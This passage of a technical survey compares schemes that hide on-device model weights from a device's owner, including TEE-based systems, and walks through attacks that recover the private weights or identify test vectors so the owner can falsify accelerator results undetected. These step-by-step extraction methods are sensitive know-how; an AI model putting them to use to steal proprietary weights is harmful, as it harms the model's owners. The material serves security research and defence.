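| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes |
| Llama-3-70B | 28,672 | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 53,248 | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

At that rate, all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B would take a little over three hours on one processor thread. Limiting the number of answers might not prevent this. If the TEE masks each token separately, one 512-token prompt gives the attacker 512 messages, so 29 such prompts are enough for one layer.

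The result is an exact copy. It solved 82.34% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the same share as the original. It ran at 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected version, because it runs without the TEE. The attack doesn't use a public base model, so it also threatens a company that trained its model from scratch.

Two simple countermeasures failed. Choosing a random subset of the stored masks for each request only increased the number of samples the attacker needed, because every subset lies in the same space. Storing more masks slowed the attack but made it no less successful. A TEE with 128 megabytes can store at most 56 masks per layer in Llama-3-8B, which would raise the number of messages the attacker needs only from 14,346 to 14,392. To fill the whole space, the TEE would have to store 14,336 masks and their products, about a gigabyte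 per layer, which is far more than the matrix itself takes up.

### Test vectors in SOTER and TSQP

SOTER and TSQP use a stored basis to check the accelerator's calculations. The TEE mixes test vectors with the real inputs. Each test vector is a random combination of the basis vectors, so the TEE can get the expected result by combining their stored results. If the accelerator returns a different result, the TEE stops. The check works only as long as the attacker cannot tell the test vectors from the real inputs.

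Here the attacker has to find the space of test vectors without being able to request samples. Saini and colleagues record two sets of traffic that contain test vectors from the same small space but different real inputs. For example, suppose that the vectors have three dimensions and every test vector is a multiple of (1, 1, 1). One set also contains the real input (1, 0, 0), and the other contains (0, 1, 0). Each set spans a plane, and the two planes meet in the line that contains the test vectors.

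With SOTER's basis of ten, slightly more than ten inference runs per set are enough to find the space that contains the test vectors. The attacker then checks whether each new vector lies in this space to identify the test vectors. They calculate the results for those correctly and can falsify all the others without the TEE detecting it.

This matters for theft as well as for the quality of the answers. Most security arguments for weight obfuscation assume that the owner follows the protocol. A company might rely on such checks to enforce this, but the broken checks cannot guarantee it. However, the simulation drew the real inputs from a normal distribution. Inputs in an actual network may share some directions, and the attacker would then need more varied traffic to separate these from the test vectors.

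### The price of fresh masks

The direct fix is to draw a fresh mask each time and compute its effect inside the TEE. For Llama-3-8B, this was 37 to 55 times slower than using stored masks. With a 128-token prompt, the first output token appeared after 187 seconds instead of 3.61. With eight simultaneous requests, the system produced 0.5 tokens per second instead of 18.6.

A trusted server could instead send the effects in single-use batches, as with TEESlice's masks, but a 1,000-token conversation with Llama-3-8B would use up roughly 500 megabytes of them, even if the TEE generated the masks themselves from a short key. The effect of one mask consists of 4,096 numbers of 4 bytes each, which comes to about half a megabyte per token over 32 layers.

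The TEE could also prepare masks while the device is idle, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation. Even on a server processor, at 70 milliseconds per layer, preparing masks for 1,000 tokens would take about 37 minutes.

*Maverick* (2026), a system for server graphics processors, prepares single-use masks in advance. Not counting this preparation, its trusted side takes 19 to 27 milliseconds per generated token, compared with 43 for MOSAIC, which makes its masks during the request.

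### Many views of the same weights

Even if every mask is new, the weights underneath stay the same, and SOTER, LoRO and ArrowCloak release another view of them whenever they change their keys. The attack by Zhou and colleagues on the four-operation disguise, which they named Collapse, compares these views. View number *t* has the form

(*W* + *S* + *L*<sub>t</sub>)*D*<sub>t</sub>*Π*<sub>t</sub>.

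Each view has a new low-rank mask, scaling and permutation, but the same sparse mask *S*. The attack needs at least four views and has three stages.

#### Aligning the columns

The attacker first has to find which columns in two views contain the same private column. Masks keep two such columns from being parallel, but the attacker can still compare whole blocks of columns by their rank, the number of independent directions they contain.

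Suppose that the masks have rank 2 and the attacker puts 32 columns from one view beside 32 from another. If both blocks contain the same 32 private columns, there are 32 private directions and 2 + 2 mask directions, so the rank is 36. If one private column differs, the rank is 37. Two blocks with nothing in common reach the maximum of 64. The attacker uses these numbers as follows:

1. Start with two random blocks and swap columns in one of them, keeping each swap that lowers the rank, until it is 36.
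2. Remove one column from each block. If the rank falls to 35, the two removed columns are versions of the same private column. If it stays at 36, they are not. Repeat this until every column in the blocks has a partner.
3. Add one new column to each complete block. A rank of 37 means that the new columns belong together, and 38 means that they do not. Continue until all the columns have partners.

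The random blocks must share more than four columns at the start. Otherwise, the rank is 64 and is not useful as a guide. For BERT-Base, whose matrices have 768 columns, Zhou and colleagues calculate that two random blocks of 80 columns share more than four about 94% of the time.

#### Removing the low-rank masks

The attacker finds the masks by intersecting spaces, as in the attack on SOTER's test vectors. With masks of rank 2, the attacker picks two separate blocks of four columns and takes each block from two views. This gives eight columns per block, which span four private directions and four mask directions. The two blocks contain different private columns but the same masks, so their spaces overlap only in the mask directions. The attacker then repeats this with another pair of views.

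The mask also hides the part of the private column that lies in the mask directions, so knowing those directions is not enough to restore the column. ArrowRevelio has to fill in the hidden part with values from the public base model. Collapse fills it in from another view, where the mask has different directions.

Take the private column (2, 1, 3, 5). In one view, the mask adds 7 to the first entry, so the attacker sees

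(9, 1, 3, 5).

In another view, the TEE has doubled the column and added 10 to the second entry, which gives

(4, 12, 6, 10).

The attacker knows which entry each mask affects but not by how much. The last two entries are unmasked in both views and are twice as large in the second, so the second view's scale is twice the first's. Halving the second view gives (2, 6, 3, 5). Its first entry is unmasked, so the attacker combines that 2 with the other entries from the first view to get the private column, (2, 1, 3, 5).

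The attacker solves a system of equations for each column because real masks do not line up with single entries. For BERT-Base with rank-2 masks, each system has 768 equations and nine unknowns. A higher rank would make this harder. The method as described needs 6*r* independent directions for masks of rank *r*, so it cannot work above rank 128 on a matrix with 768 rows.

#### Using the public base model

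The private matrix remains, with the sparse mask still applied and its columns scaled and permuted. The attacker undoes the scaling and permutation as in ArrowMatch, replaces suspicious entries with public values as in the attack on NNSplitter, and finishes with a short round of training.

Only this last stage requires a public base model. If a company trained its model from scratch, the attacker could still remove the low-rank masks, but they would need another way to undo the permutation and scaling.

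### How close the copies came

Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on BERT-Base, the image classifier ViT-Base and two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5. The three language models each judged film reviews, decided whether one sentence follows from another, and decided whether a sentence answers a question. ViT-Base classified the photographs in CIFAR-100. The attacker could use up to 1% as much data as the original training set contained, which is about 670 labelled examples for the film reviews and 3,900 for the largest task. At ten answers a second, collecting 3,900 examples takes under seven minutes.

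The surrogates averaged about 90.5% against the five published schemes, compared with 62.5% at the black-box level and 91.1% with unprotected weights. In every combination of model, task and scheme, the surrogate was within three percentage points of the one built from unprotected weights. An attacker who started training directly from the disguised weights reached about 40%, well below the black-box level.

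The accuracy comes mainly from the steps before the final training. In three runs on BERT-Base against all four operations together, the attack had already aligned every column, recovered the low-rank masks with 99.97% similarity and found the complete permutation when training began.

The results against NNSplitter, TSQP and TransLinkGuard do not depend on comparing views. These schemes keep their keys fixed and use no low-rank mask, so the third stage is enough against them. Only LoRO, ArrowCloak and the combination of all four operations test the first two stages.

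### When changing keys helps the attacker

Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing keys can help the attacker when the obfuscation is lightweight, although it is normally good practice because it limits what an attacker can do with any one key. A low-rank mask covers only a few directions of the matrix, so a new key that covers different directions reveals what the old one hid. If a scheme changes its keys after every ten prompts, the attacker has the four views needed for Collapse by the 31st prompt.

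Their argument for this is algebraic, and they did not measure how the surrogate's accuracy changes with the number of views, so it is unclear how much frequent key changes would help an attacker in practice. Fixed keys are not safe either, because ArrowRevelio breaks ArrowCloak with a single view. Changing keys would do no harm if each view were masked with a fresh one-time pad, because any number of such views would still contain no information about the weights, but the TEE would again have to remove a fully random mask.

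A company could also change the sparse mask each time. Zhou and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the attacker could respond by repeating the rank tests on random selections of rows, looking for samples with no masked entries. With blocks of 80 columns from each view, a sample needs about 160 rows for the rank to be informative, so it contains about 25,600 entries. If the mask changes 0.002% of the weights, as in NNSplitter, more than half of these samples would have no masked entries. If it changes 1%, each sample would have about 256 and practically none would be free of them, so the attacker would need another way to align the columns.

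### Two figures for LoRO

Xiong reported a relative accuracy of 0.94 for LoRO, and Collapse reached 1.45, but these figures cannot be compared directly because the black-box levels differ. In Xiong's tests, earlier schemes reached at least 3.37, so some black-box surrogates were at most 30% accurate. In the tests of Collapse, even a fully exposed model reached only 1.46.

In its own experiment, Collapse closed 98% of the gap between the black-box level and the open-weights level, while Xiong's attacker did worse than an attacker who had only queries.

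The likely reason is the choice of attack. Xiong's slides show one method against each of the older disguises: matching against permutations, comparing variances against scaling, and searching for unusual entries against sparse masks. None of these methods targets a low-rank mask. Since LoRO's layers share their mask factors, an attacker who finds the mask directions in one layer may be able to look for them in others.

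## Obfuscation that comes closer to the black-box level

The fast obfuscation schemes hide many weights with few secrets. For example, column scaling hides the 589,824 weights of a 768 × 768 matrix with only 768 secret factors, so an attacker with the public base model has far more equations than unknowns. Stronger schemes mix the private columns together, use more secrets, or do both. Some are supported by experiments in which known attacks failed, and others by a mathematical proof.

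### Mixing weights in groups

GroupCover, a 2024 method for convolutional networks, divides a layer's weight vectors into groups. It replaces each vector with a secret combination of all the vectors in its group, so ArrowMatch can no longer pair one released vector with one public vector. The TEE applies the inverse combination to the results. With *n* vectors in groups of *g*, the inverse takes *ng* multiplications per input row, while undoing scaling takes *n* divisions.

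The evidence for GroupCover is that known attacks failed against it. Zhou and colleagues object that it forms its groups by the distance between weight vectors, not at random. They argue that an attacker could calculate similar distances from the public base model and guess the groups, but they did not test this.

Random groups would remove that clue, but an attacker might still be able to identify small groups. Suppose the public columns are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the first two private columns are (1, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 1, 0.05). If the TEE releases twice the first private column plus three times the second, the result is (2.3, 3.2, 0.15), and the two large entries show which columns it combined. With a real matrix, the attacker would first have to write the released column as a combination of the public ones, which is ordinary linear algebra if the public columns are independent.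 Combining all the columns would leave no such pattern, but undoing it would take as long as undoing a fully random mask.

ConvShatter, from January 2026, splits convolution kernels into parts and adds decoys. Splitting works because convolution is linear. For example, the kernel (4, 7) is the sum of (1, 9) and (3, −2), so adding the results for the two parts gives the result for the whole kernel. The evidence for ConvShatter is also that it resists known attacks. This doesn't rule out that an attacker could use the public base model to find the parts that add up to something close to a public kernel.

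### Mixing rows and columns

Zhou and colleagues designed a stronger disguise after their Collapse attack had broken the combination of all four fast operations. It uses mixing matrices of the form

*M* = *Π*<sub>1</sub>*D*<sub>1</sub> + *Π*<sub>2</sub>*D*<sub>2</sub>,

where each *Π* reorders columns and each *D* scales them. Every column of *WM* therefore combines two private columns. They choose *M* so that its inverse also has few non-zero entries, which lets the TEE undo the mixing quickly.

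The full scheme mixes rows too. The TEE sends the accelerator *XM*<sub>X</sub> instead of *X* and releases

*O*(*W*) = *M*<sub>X</sub><sup>−1</sup>(*W* + *L* + *S*)*M*<sub>W</sub>,

where *L* and *S* are the low-rank and sparse masks from the earlier schemes. The two matrices for the rows cancel in the product. The TEE then undoes *M*<sub>W</sub> and subtracts *XL* and *XS*.

This example of the steps uses the matrix from the first section and omits the two masks. With *W* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and *X* = (5, 6), the correct result is (23, 34).

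1. The TEE chooses *M*<sub>W</sub> = [[1, 1], [1, 2]] and *M*<sub>X</sub> = [[2, 1], [1, 1]].
2. Mixing the columns gives *WM*<sub>W</sub> = [[3, 5], [7, 11]]. Mixing the rows as well gives the released matrix, [[−4, −6], [11, 17]].
3. The TEE sends *XM*<sub>X</sub> = (16, 11), and the accelerator returns (57, 91).
4. The TEE multiplies this by the inverse of *M*<sub>W</sub>, which is [[2, −1], [−1, 1]], and gets (23, 34).

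The ratios within the private columns, 3 and 2, no longer appear in the released matrix, so an attacker who compares column directions has nothing to match.

#### What the test measured

Zhou and colleagues ran Collapse against this disguise on nine combinations of model and task. Relative accuracy averaged 1.00 and ranged from 0.78 to 1.31. The strongest earlier scheme averaged 1.46.

They ran the attack "without a defense-specific adaptation" and do not claim that the scheme is secure in general. Collapse relies on column directions, so its failure was to be expected. For the image classifier, its surrogate reached 53.40%, while a black-box surrogate that ignored the released weights reached 68.44%. If the attacker had used the black-box surrogate wherever it was better, the average ratio would have been 1.06.

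The highest ratio came from the smaller Qwen2.5 model on film reviews, where the surrogate reached 66.94% and the black-box surrogate 51.17%. Because 51.17% is close to guessing, the high ratio may reflect poor black-box training rather than a leak.

#### How an attacker might adapt

For a 768 × 768 matrix, the two mixing matrices contain about 3,072 non-zero numbers between them. That is four times as many secrets as column scaling uses, but still far fewer than the number of weights. If *W*<sub>0</sub> is the public version of the matrix, and the additive masks are left out, then

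*W*<sub>0</sub>*M*<sub>W</sub> ≈ *M*<sub>X</sub>*O*(*W*).

The attacker knows *W*<sub>0</sub> and *O*(*W*). The equation is linear in the secret entries, nearly all of which are zero, and many methods exist for finding such sparse solutions. The additive masks and the changes from fine-tuning would make the search harder.

The first layer may be easier to attack. An attacker who can estimate *X* from the public model's word embeddings also sees *XM*<sub>X</sub>, and enough tokens processed under the same key would determine *M*<sub>X</sub> approximately. Only the column mixing and the additive masks would then remain. Zhou and colleagues leave attacks on the mixing matrices to future work, so it is unknown how well the scheme would resist them.

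#### The delay

In the Python prototype, one of BERT-Base's 12 blocks took 903 milliseconds for 768 tokens, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak. All 12 blocks would take about 11 seconds. Moving data and recovering results took 84% of the time and the graphics processor under 1%, so an optimised implementation could be much faster. The mixing itself adds little delay compared with earlier disguises, so the scheme is attractive if it withstands attacks adapted to it.

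### Why prior knowledge weakens a guarantee

Mathematical guarantees for obfuscation often assume that the attacker has no prior knowledge of the matrix. *Low-Rank Masking for Single-Server Matrix Multiplication* (Cohen, D'Oliveira and Sprintson, 2026) gives an unusually precise example for matrices whose entries come from a finite number system with *q* values, such as the remainders modulo a prime.

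If every possible matrix is equally likely, a random mask of rank *r* hides individual facts well. When the entries are 0 or 1 and the mask has rank 10, even an attacker with unlimited computing power has at most a 50.05% chance of guessing a particular entry correctly. Multiplying the masked matrix by secret invertible matrices provably cannot improve the general secrecy measure by more than a factor of two.

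For an attacker who has the public base model, some matrices are far more likely than others. Cohen and colleagues extend their bound to this case by multiplying the attacker's possible advantage by 2<sup>*Δ*/2</sup>, where *Δ* measures in bits how concentrated the likely inputs are. In the example with rank 10, once *Δ* reaches 20, the bound no longer rules out an attacker who always guesses correctly. A public model with millions of similar weights raises *Δ* far above 20, so the guarantee, though correct, gives almost no protection to a fine-tuned model.

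### Amulet

Most weight obfuscation schemes return data to the TEE after every layer for the non-linear steps. In *SLIM*, a scheme for language models presented at ICML 2026, Wang and colleagues attribute the slowness of schemes with security guarantees to these frequent interactions.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, reduced them to two per inference. The TEE masks the input at the start and unmasks the answer at the end, and the accelerator does everything in between. To make this possible, the TEE draws dense random matrices *Q*<sub>0</sub>, *Q*<sub>1</sub> and so on, and releases the weights of layer *i* as

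*Q*<sub>i−1</sub><sup>−1</sup>*W*<sub>i</sub>*Q*<sub>i</sub>.

It also draws a fresh matrix *P* for each inference. If the accelerator starts with *PXQ*<sub>0</sub>, the first layer gives *PXW*<sub>1</sub>*Q*<sub>1</sub>, because *Q*<sub>0</sub> cancels. This result already has the mask that the second layer needs. A separate one-time mask on the input is meant to stop the owner from learning anything by choosing special inputs.

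#### The theorems and their premises

Mao and colleagues present three theorems, one each for the input, the linear layers and the non-linear layers. Together they are meant to show that everything exposed to the accelerator has zero mutual information with the weights. Mutual information measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another, and it is zero only if the two are independent.

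The theorems assume that:

- the TEE draws the masking matrices independently and uniformly from all invertible matrices;
- it uses new one-time masks and new random orders for each inference;
- the attacker cannot see inside the TEE.

Mao and colleagues claim this result for any polynomial number of inferences. If it were true, it would also hold against an attacker who has the public base model, because the attacker cannot learn how the weights differ from the public ones from observations that are independent of the weights. The owner could learn only from the labels, as the relative claim requires.

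But the formulas in the paper contradict the theorems. One problem is that no uniform distribution exists over all invertible real matrices. Amulet instead draws the entries of its masks from between −1 and 1. The proof shows that any weight matrix could have produced the released one, but not that all are equally likely to have done so.

A layer with a single weight *w* shows the difference. The TEE would release *ws*/*q*, where *s* and *q* are random numbers between −1 and 1. In absolute value, this number is within a factor of ten of *w* 90% of the time. An attacker who sees 0.02 therefore has good reason to think *w* is closer to 0.01 than to 100.

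Computing modulo a prime would allow uniform masks, but the released matrix would still have the same rank as the original. The rank of a trained matrix usually reveals little, so this leak matters less than the one in the non-linear steps.

#### What the non-linear steps expose

ReLU gives the wrong result on a densely mixed vector, so Amulet replaces the dense mask with a weaker one before the accelerator applies ReLU. The weaker mask multiplies each hidden value by several secret numbers and shuffles the products.

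The multipliers have to be positive, because ReLU would otherwise keep the wrong values. Suppose the hidden values are 3 and −2, and each is multiplied by 0.5 and by 2. The values visible on the accelerator are then 1.5, 6, −1 and −4 in a secret order, and the attacker learns that half of the hidden values are positive. If the hidden values were 3 and 2, all four products would be positive. The visible values therefore depend on the hidden values, contrary to the theorem.

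The leak is greater with GELU, the smooth function that BERT and GPT-2 use in place of ReLU. Scaling a value before GELU does not scale the result by the same factor, so Amulet sets one multiplier to 1 and keeps only the results computed with it. If the hidden values are 3 and −2 and the multipliers are 1 and 0.4, the accelerator receives 3, 1.2, −2 and −0.8. It also receives the matrices that pick out the results to keep, and their non-zero entries mark the positions of 3 and −2. The attacker can therefore read the true hidden values, although not in their original order.

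This can expose weights directly. Consider a network in which GELU follows the first layer, and ignore the constants that the layer adds:

1. The input (1, 0, 0, …) produces the first row of the weight matrix in a shuffled order, for example 2 and 5.
2. The input (0, 1, 0, …) produces the second row, for example 7 and 1.
3. The input (1, 1, 0, …) produces the sums of the two rows, for example 12 and 3. Since 5 + 7 = 12 and 2 + 1 = 3, the attacker knows which numbers belong to the same column.

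The attacker can add the other rows in the same way. Having the public base model makes it even easier to put the numbers in order, because the attacker already knows their approximate values.

In BERT and GPT-2, attention comes before the first GELU, so the attack would need more steps. But Amulet also exposes the attention scores, though not the order of the tokens, and none of the three theorems covers this calculation. A score is the product of two tokens' hidden vectors with the layer's query and key weights. If the attacker can work out those vectors in the first block, each recorded score gives another linear equation for the weights.

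Mao and colleagues compared the distributions of the original and released weights and found that they looked very different. This comparison does not test for leaks in the hidden values, and they did not try to recover the weights in an experiment.

Amulet's proof therefore does not establish the relative claim for an attacker who records many inferences, whether or not the attacker has the public base model. Moving the non-linear steps back into the TEE would close this leak but bring back the interactions that Amulet was designed to avoid.

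#### Amulet's speed and storage

On a laptop with an Intel TEE and an Nvidia graphics processor, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model, but was 8 to 9 times as fast as running the model entirely in the TEE. Every protected model tested chose the same class as the original.

These times exclude the preparation of one-time masks, which took 0.006 seconds per inference for ResNet18 and about 0.7 seconds for BERT-Base and the smallest GPT-2. If a language model needed a new set for each generated token, preparing the masks for a 100-token answer would take over a minute. The extra matrices for non-linear steps also increased storage, from 43 to 56 megabytes for ResNet18 and from 223 to 677 for ResNet152.

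### MOSAIC and masks based on hard problems

MOSAIC, published in July 2026 by Chiang, Zingg and colleagues, hides the inputs and the weights from untrusted graphics processors. According to *Maverick*, its security depends on the difficulty of the problems Learning with Errors and Learning Parity with Noise. Unlike in Learning with Errors, most equations in Learning Parity with Noise are exact, but a few contain arbitrary errors, and the attacker does not know which.

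#### A way to make masks cheaply

Maverick hides inputs using a version of Learning Parity with Noise, which shows how such a problem can replace the ten stored masks from the previous section. It forms each mask by combining a secret random selection of vectors, 154 out of 131,072 for an input of 16,384 numbers. It calculates the product of each vector with the weight matrix in advance, so it can remove the mask by combining the 154 corresponding products.

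These masks do not all lie in a small space that an attacker could find from a few samples. If the problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient attacker can tell the masks from fully random ones. Recording more requests helps little, because an attacker's advantage over *k* requests is at most *k* times the advantage over one.

Maverick can store the products openly because it protects the inputs to a public model. A company with secret weights would also have to hide the products, which contain eight times as many numbers as the matrix. For the 224-megabyte matrix in Llama-3-8B, the products would take about 1.8 gigabytes per layer, far more than a phone's TEE can hold. Encrypting the products and storing them outside the TEE would not be enough by itself, because the phone's owner could learn the secret selection by watching which ones the TEE fetched.

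#### What the guarantee covers and costs

If masks look random to every efficient attacker, the masked weights look the same to such an attacker whatever the original weights were. The public base model then doesn't help the attacker. Recording many inferences doesn't help either, as long as the proof covers every reuse of the masked weights. A scheme can avoid the flaw in ArrowCloak's appeal to Learning with Errors by drawing the random lists and errors itself, as these problems require.

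MOSAIC adds random noise to the calculation, so the result has a small chance of being wrong. It also does not check what the untrusted processors return.

Maverick tested MOSAIC's code on Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with about 72 billion weights, using one trusted and three untrusted Nvidia H200 processors in the same data-centre machine. The masked weights took up about 290 gigabytes, and MOSAIC generated 1.8 tokens per second. The untrusted processors took 479 milliseconds per token, about 11 times as long as the trusted one.

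MOSAIC does not suit an edge device. The 290 gigabytes work out to about four bytes per weight, so a model with eight billion weights would need about 32 gigabytes, more memory than any ordinary smartphone has. MOSAIC also relies on a trusted graphics processor, which most customers' devices lack.

### Cryptography without trusted hardware

Homomorphic encryption gives strong protection but is even slower. *MOAI* (ICLR 2026) runs BERT-Base on encrypted inputs. On one graphics processor, it averages 2.36 minutes per input when processing many inputs together, less than half the time of the previous best system of its kind. The row-and-column mixing prototype would take about 11 seconds, although the inputs may differ in length.

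MOAI encrypts the customer's data but not the weights. Hiding the weights from a device's owner would mean encrypting them too, and multiplying two encrypted matrices generally takes longer than multiplying an encrypted matrix by an unencrypted one.

Memory is another obstacle. As Shokri and Tsoutsos (2026) explain in *Terrazzo*, the most widely used encryption scheme for this purpose has no built-in matrix multiplication. A newer scheme has it, but a direct implementation would need terabytes of graphics memory even for small language models. *Terrazzo* is an attempt to reduce that requirement.

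Multi-party computation splits secret data into shares, and several computers each work on one share. Cohen and colleagues note that such protocols for matrix multiplication can hide the inputs perfectly, but only if the number of computers that pool what they see stays below a limit. A phone's owner controls every processor outside the TEE, so the vendor would have to run part of the calculation on its own server. The model would then not work offline, and the phone and the server would have to exchange data throughout.

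The table compares the main schemes.

| Scheme | Evidence | Main assumption | Delay or computing cost | Known attack or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupCover | Known attacks failed | The attacker cannot work out the groups | *ng* multiplications in the TEE per input row | The public base model may reveal the groups, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this |
| Row-and-column mixing | Collapse reached an average relative accuracy of 1.00 | No adapted attack does much better | 903 milliseconds per BERT-Base block | Zhou and colleagues tested no adapted attack |
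| Amulet | Three theorems | Uniform secret masks, fresh for each inference where required | 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model, plus preparation | Non-linear steps expose signs or hidden values |
| MOSAIC | Security based on hard problems | Learning with Errors and Learning Parity with Noise are hard | 1.8 tokens per second on four data-centre processors | Does not check the returned results |
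| Homomorphic encryption (MOAI) | Security based on a hard problem | The encryption is secure | 2.36 minutes per BERT-Base input | Does not hide the weights from the computer that runs the model |

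## Keeping every weight inside protected hardware

A company can keep every decrypted weight inside the protected hardware instead of giving the accelerator obfuscated weights. The device keeps the model file in ordinary storage under conventional encryption, and only the TEE has the key and access to the decrypted weights.

If the hardware's protection isn't broken, the device's owner sees only inputs and answers, so this design by definition limits the owner to black-box attacks. Li and colleagues regard this as the most any TEE can guarantee, because the owner can still query the model offline.

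In practice, the owner can also measure how long each step takes and how much memory it uses. These measurements may reveal something about the architecture, which the usual threat model assumes the attacker already knows.

### Where the fiftyfold slowdown came from

Researchers long considered this design too slow. Zhang and colleagues cite a slowdown of up to 50 times, a figure from *Slalom* (2018), whose experiments used a desktop computer. The TEE ran on a single processor thread, because Intel's SGX had no native multi-threading inside the protected area, while the work outside the TEE ran on a powerful graphics card, an Nvidia TITAN XP. Much of the slowdown therefore came from the difference between one processor thread and a graphics card, not from the isolation itself.

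Measurements from *TensorShield* support this reading. On a mobile board with a graphics processor, its partial shielding was up to 25 times as fast as methods with full protection, one of which ran the whole model in the TEE. On a Raspberry Pi 3B+, which has no graphics acceleration, it was at most 2.5 times as fast.

The same gap exists for language models. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexServe*, timed the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on a 128-token prompt. The computation took 30 seconds on the main processor and 1.9 seconds on the NPU. Most of the delay would disappear if the TEE could use the NPU.

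### Bringing the accelerator inside

A phone's NPU is usually part of the same chip as the main processor and shares its memory. The TEE can use it safely if the system controls three things:

1. **Commands.** Software operates the NPU by writing to certain memory addresses. While the NPU works on the protected model, the ordinary operating system must not be able to write there.
2. **Memory access.** The NPU fetches weights from memory without going through the main processor. It has to reach the protected memory, but other devices must not, and no ordinary job may use the NPU to copy the weights out.
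3. **Leftover data.** When the NPU returns to ordinary apps, it must not still contain any part of the model.

The NPU can then compute with the real weights at full speed, and the TEE has no disguise to remove after each layer.

### ASGARD: a protected virtual machine

*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) enforces these rules with a hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating system and controls which memory the operating system can reach. The hypervisor keeps a table that translates the addresses Android uses into physical memory locations. If the hypervisor removes a location from the table, Android cannot address that location. Similar tables limit which memory the NPU and other devices can reach.

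The model runs in a virtual machine, a separate software environment with its own small operating system. It works as follows:

1. When the device starts, it verifies the hypervisor, which takes control of the tables and the NPU's reset function before an attacker can interfere. The virtual machine starts only if the device's start-up software is locked and the model company has signed the machine's contents.
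2. The virtual machine uses a secret key from the device to prove to the company's server that it is genuine. This proof is called attestation. The server then sends the model over an encrypted connection.
3. The hypervisor gives the virtual machine exclusive use of the NPU. The machine returns a label without probabilities, and the hypervisor resets the NPU before ordinary apps use it again.
4. Before shutting down, the virtual machine encrypts the model and saves it in ordinary storage for next time.

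The prototype used a Rockchip RK3588S chip, and the virtual machine had one processor core and 512 megabytes of memory. Most of the delay came from operations that the NPU does not support. Each time the NPU reaches one, it signals the main processor to take over. Android handles these signals, so the virtual machine has to stop and hand control to Android.

The decoder of Lite Transformer, a small text model, had 38 handovers per run, which made the protected version 34% slower than the unprotected one. Moon and colleagues reduced the handovers to 20 and the slowdown to 3% by grouping unsupported operations that did not depend on each other.

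On MobileNetV1, a small image classifier, ASGARD took 2% longer than the unprotected model and was 4.3 times as fast as a simulation of the obfuscation scheme ShadowNet. Even with its obfuscation switched off, ShadowNet was slower than ASGARD because execution moves between the TEE and the accelerator so often. On this chip, obfuscation had lost its main advantage, speed, although the comparison covers only one small model.

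### TZ-LLM: decrypting one layer while computing another

The networks in ASGARD's tests fit easily into 512 megabytes. A language model can need far more, and freeing the contiguous blocks of memory that TrustZone requires takes time. In a simple TrustZone version of Llama-3-8B, preparation took 11.6 seconds before the model could start processing the prompt. Freeing memory for the weights took about 4.2 seconds, reading them from storage took 4.1 and decrypting them took 0.9. Starting the software took most of the rest.

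TZ-LLM, which Wang and colleagues presented at the EuroSys conference in 2026, does much of this work during the computation. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the TEE can prepare the second layer while the NPU computes the first. For each part of the model:

1. The ordinary operating system frees the memory next to the block that is already protected.
2. It copies the encrypted weights from storage into the freed memory.
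3. The TEE extends its protection over that memory and only then decrypts the weights.

Suppose a model has 32 layers, and each takes 0.1 seconds to prepare and 0.3 seconds to compute. Doing every step in sequence would take 12.8 seconds. If the device prepares the next layer while it computes the current one, only the first preparation adds to the wait, so the total is 0.1 + 32 × 0.3 = 9.7 seconds.

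Overlap helps less with a short prompt. If each layer takes only 0.05 seconds to compute, the NPU waits for the weights, and the total is about 3.25 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for a model already in memory. TZ-LLM therefore keeps the first layers in protected memory between requests if there is room. It erases the others from last to first so the protected block stays contiguous.

#### Sharing the neural processor

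Ordinary apps also need the NPU. Its ordinary driver, the software that operates it, has about 60,000 lines of code, and an error in any of them could endanger the TEE. Wang and colleagues wrote a TEE driver of about 1,000 lines that only starts protected jobs and collects their results. The ordinary driver still manages the queue and the power supply.

When a protected job reaches the front of the queue, the TEE blocks ordinary commands to the NPU and waits for any running job to finish. It lets the NPU read protected memory only after that, because an ordinary job that was still running could copy the weights out. The TEE also numbers its jobs so that the ordinary system cannot repeat them or change their order.

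#### The remaining delay

The test device was an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a single-board computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. On three sets of realistic prompts, TZ-LLM cut the wait for the first token by 76% to 91% compared with the simple TrustZone version.

TZ-LLM was still slightly slower than an unprotected model that also had to load from storage. Compared with an unprotected model already in memory, its overhead reached 8.5 times in the worst case, but was 13% to 19% with 512-token prompts.

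### FlexServe: protecting scattered memory

FlexServe, published in March 2026, doesn't need an unbroken block of memory because its hypervisor can protect small pages wherever they are. On a NanoPC-T6 board with 16 gigabytes of memory, half of it in use, setting aside 8 gigabytes this way took 0.57 seconds, compared with 6.44 seconds for an unbroken block.

The ordinary operating system still manages this memory and can reclaim it when other apps need it, but it cannot read a page until FlexServe has erased the weights there. In the tests, other apps kept 97.2% of their normal performance. FlexServe produced the first token 2.44 times as fast on average as a TrustZone version that already overlapped its steps and used the NPU.

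TZ-LLM had rejected this approach because the additional address table slows ordinary apps, by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at most in its tests. Wu and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.5% with a different set of programs. FlexServe switches the table off when the model is idle, but Wang and colleagues point out that a system must erase the protected memory before doing this, so the next request cannot reuse weights left there.

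| System | Device | Models | Memory | Delay compared with an unprotected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASGARD | Rockchip RK3588S | Six small image and text networks | 512 megabytes for the virtual machine | From 1.4% faster to 6.1% slower |
| TZ-LLM | Orange Pi 5 Plus, 16 gigabytes | Four language models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights | 1.0 to 7.9 gigabytes of weights | First token 5% to 28% later if both load from storage; later tokens 1.3% to 4.9% slower |
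| FlexServe | NanoPC-T6, 16 gigabytes | Language models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights | Up to 8 gigabytes of protected memory | Later tokens 0.6% to 6.3% slower |

ASGARD's one speed-up probably comes from the grouping of operations, which could help an unprotected model too.

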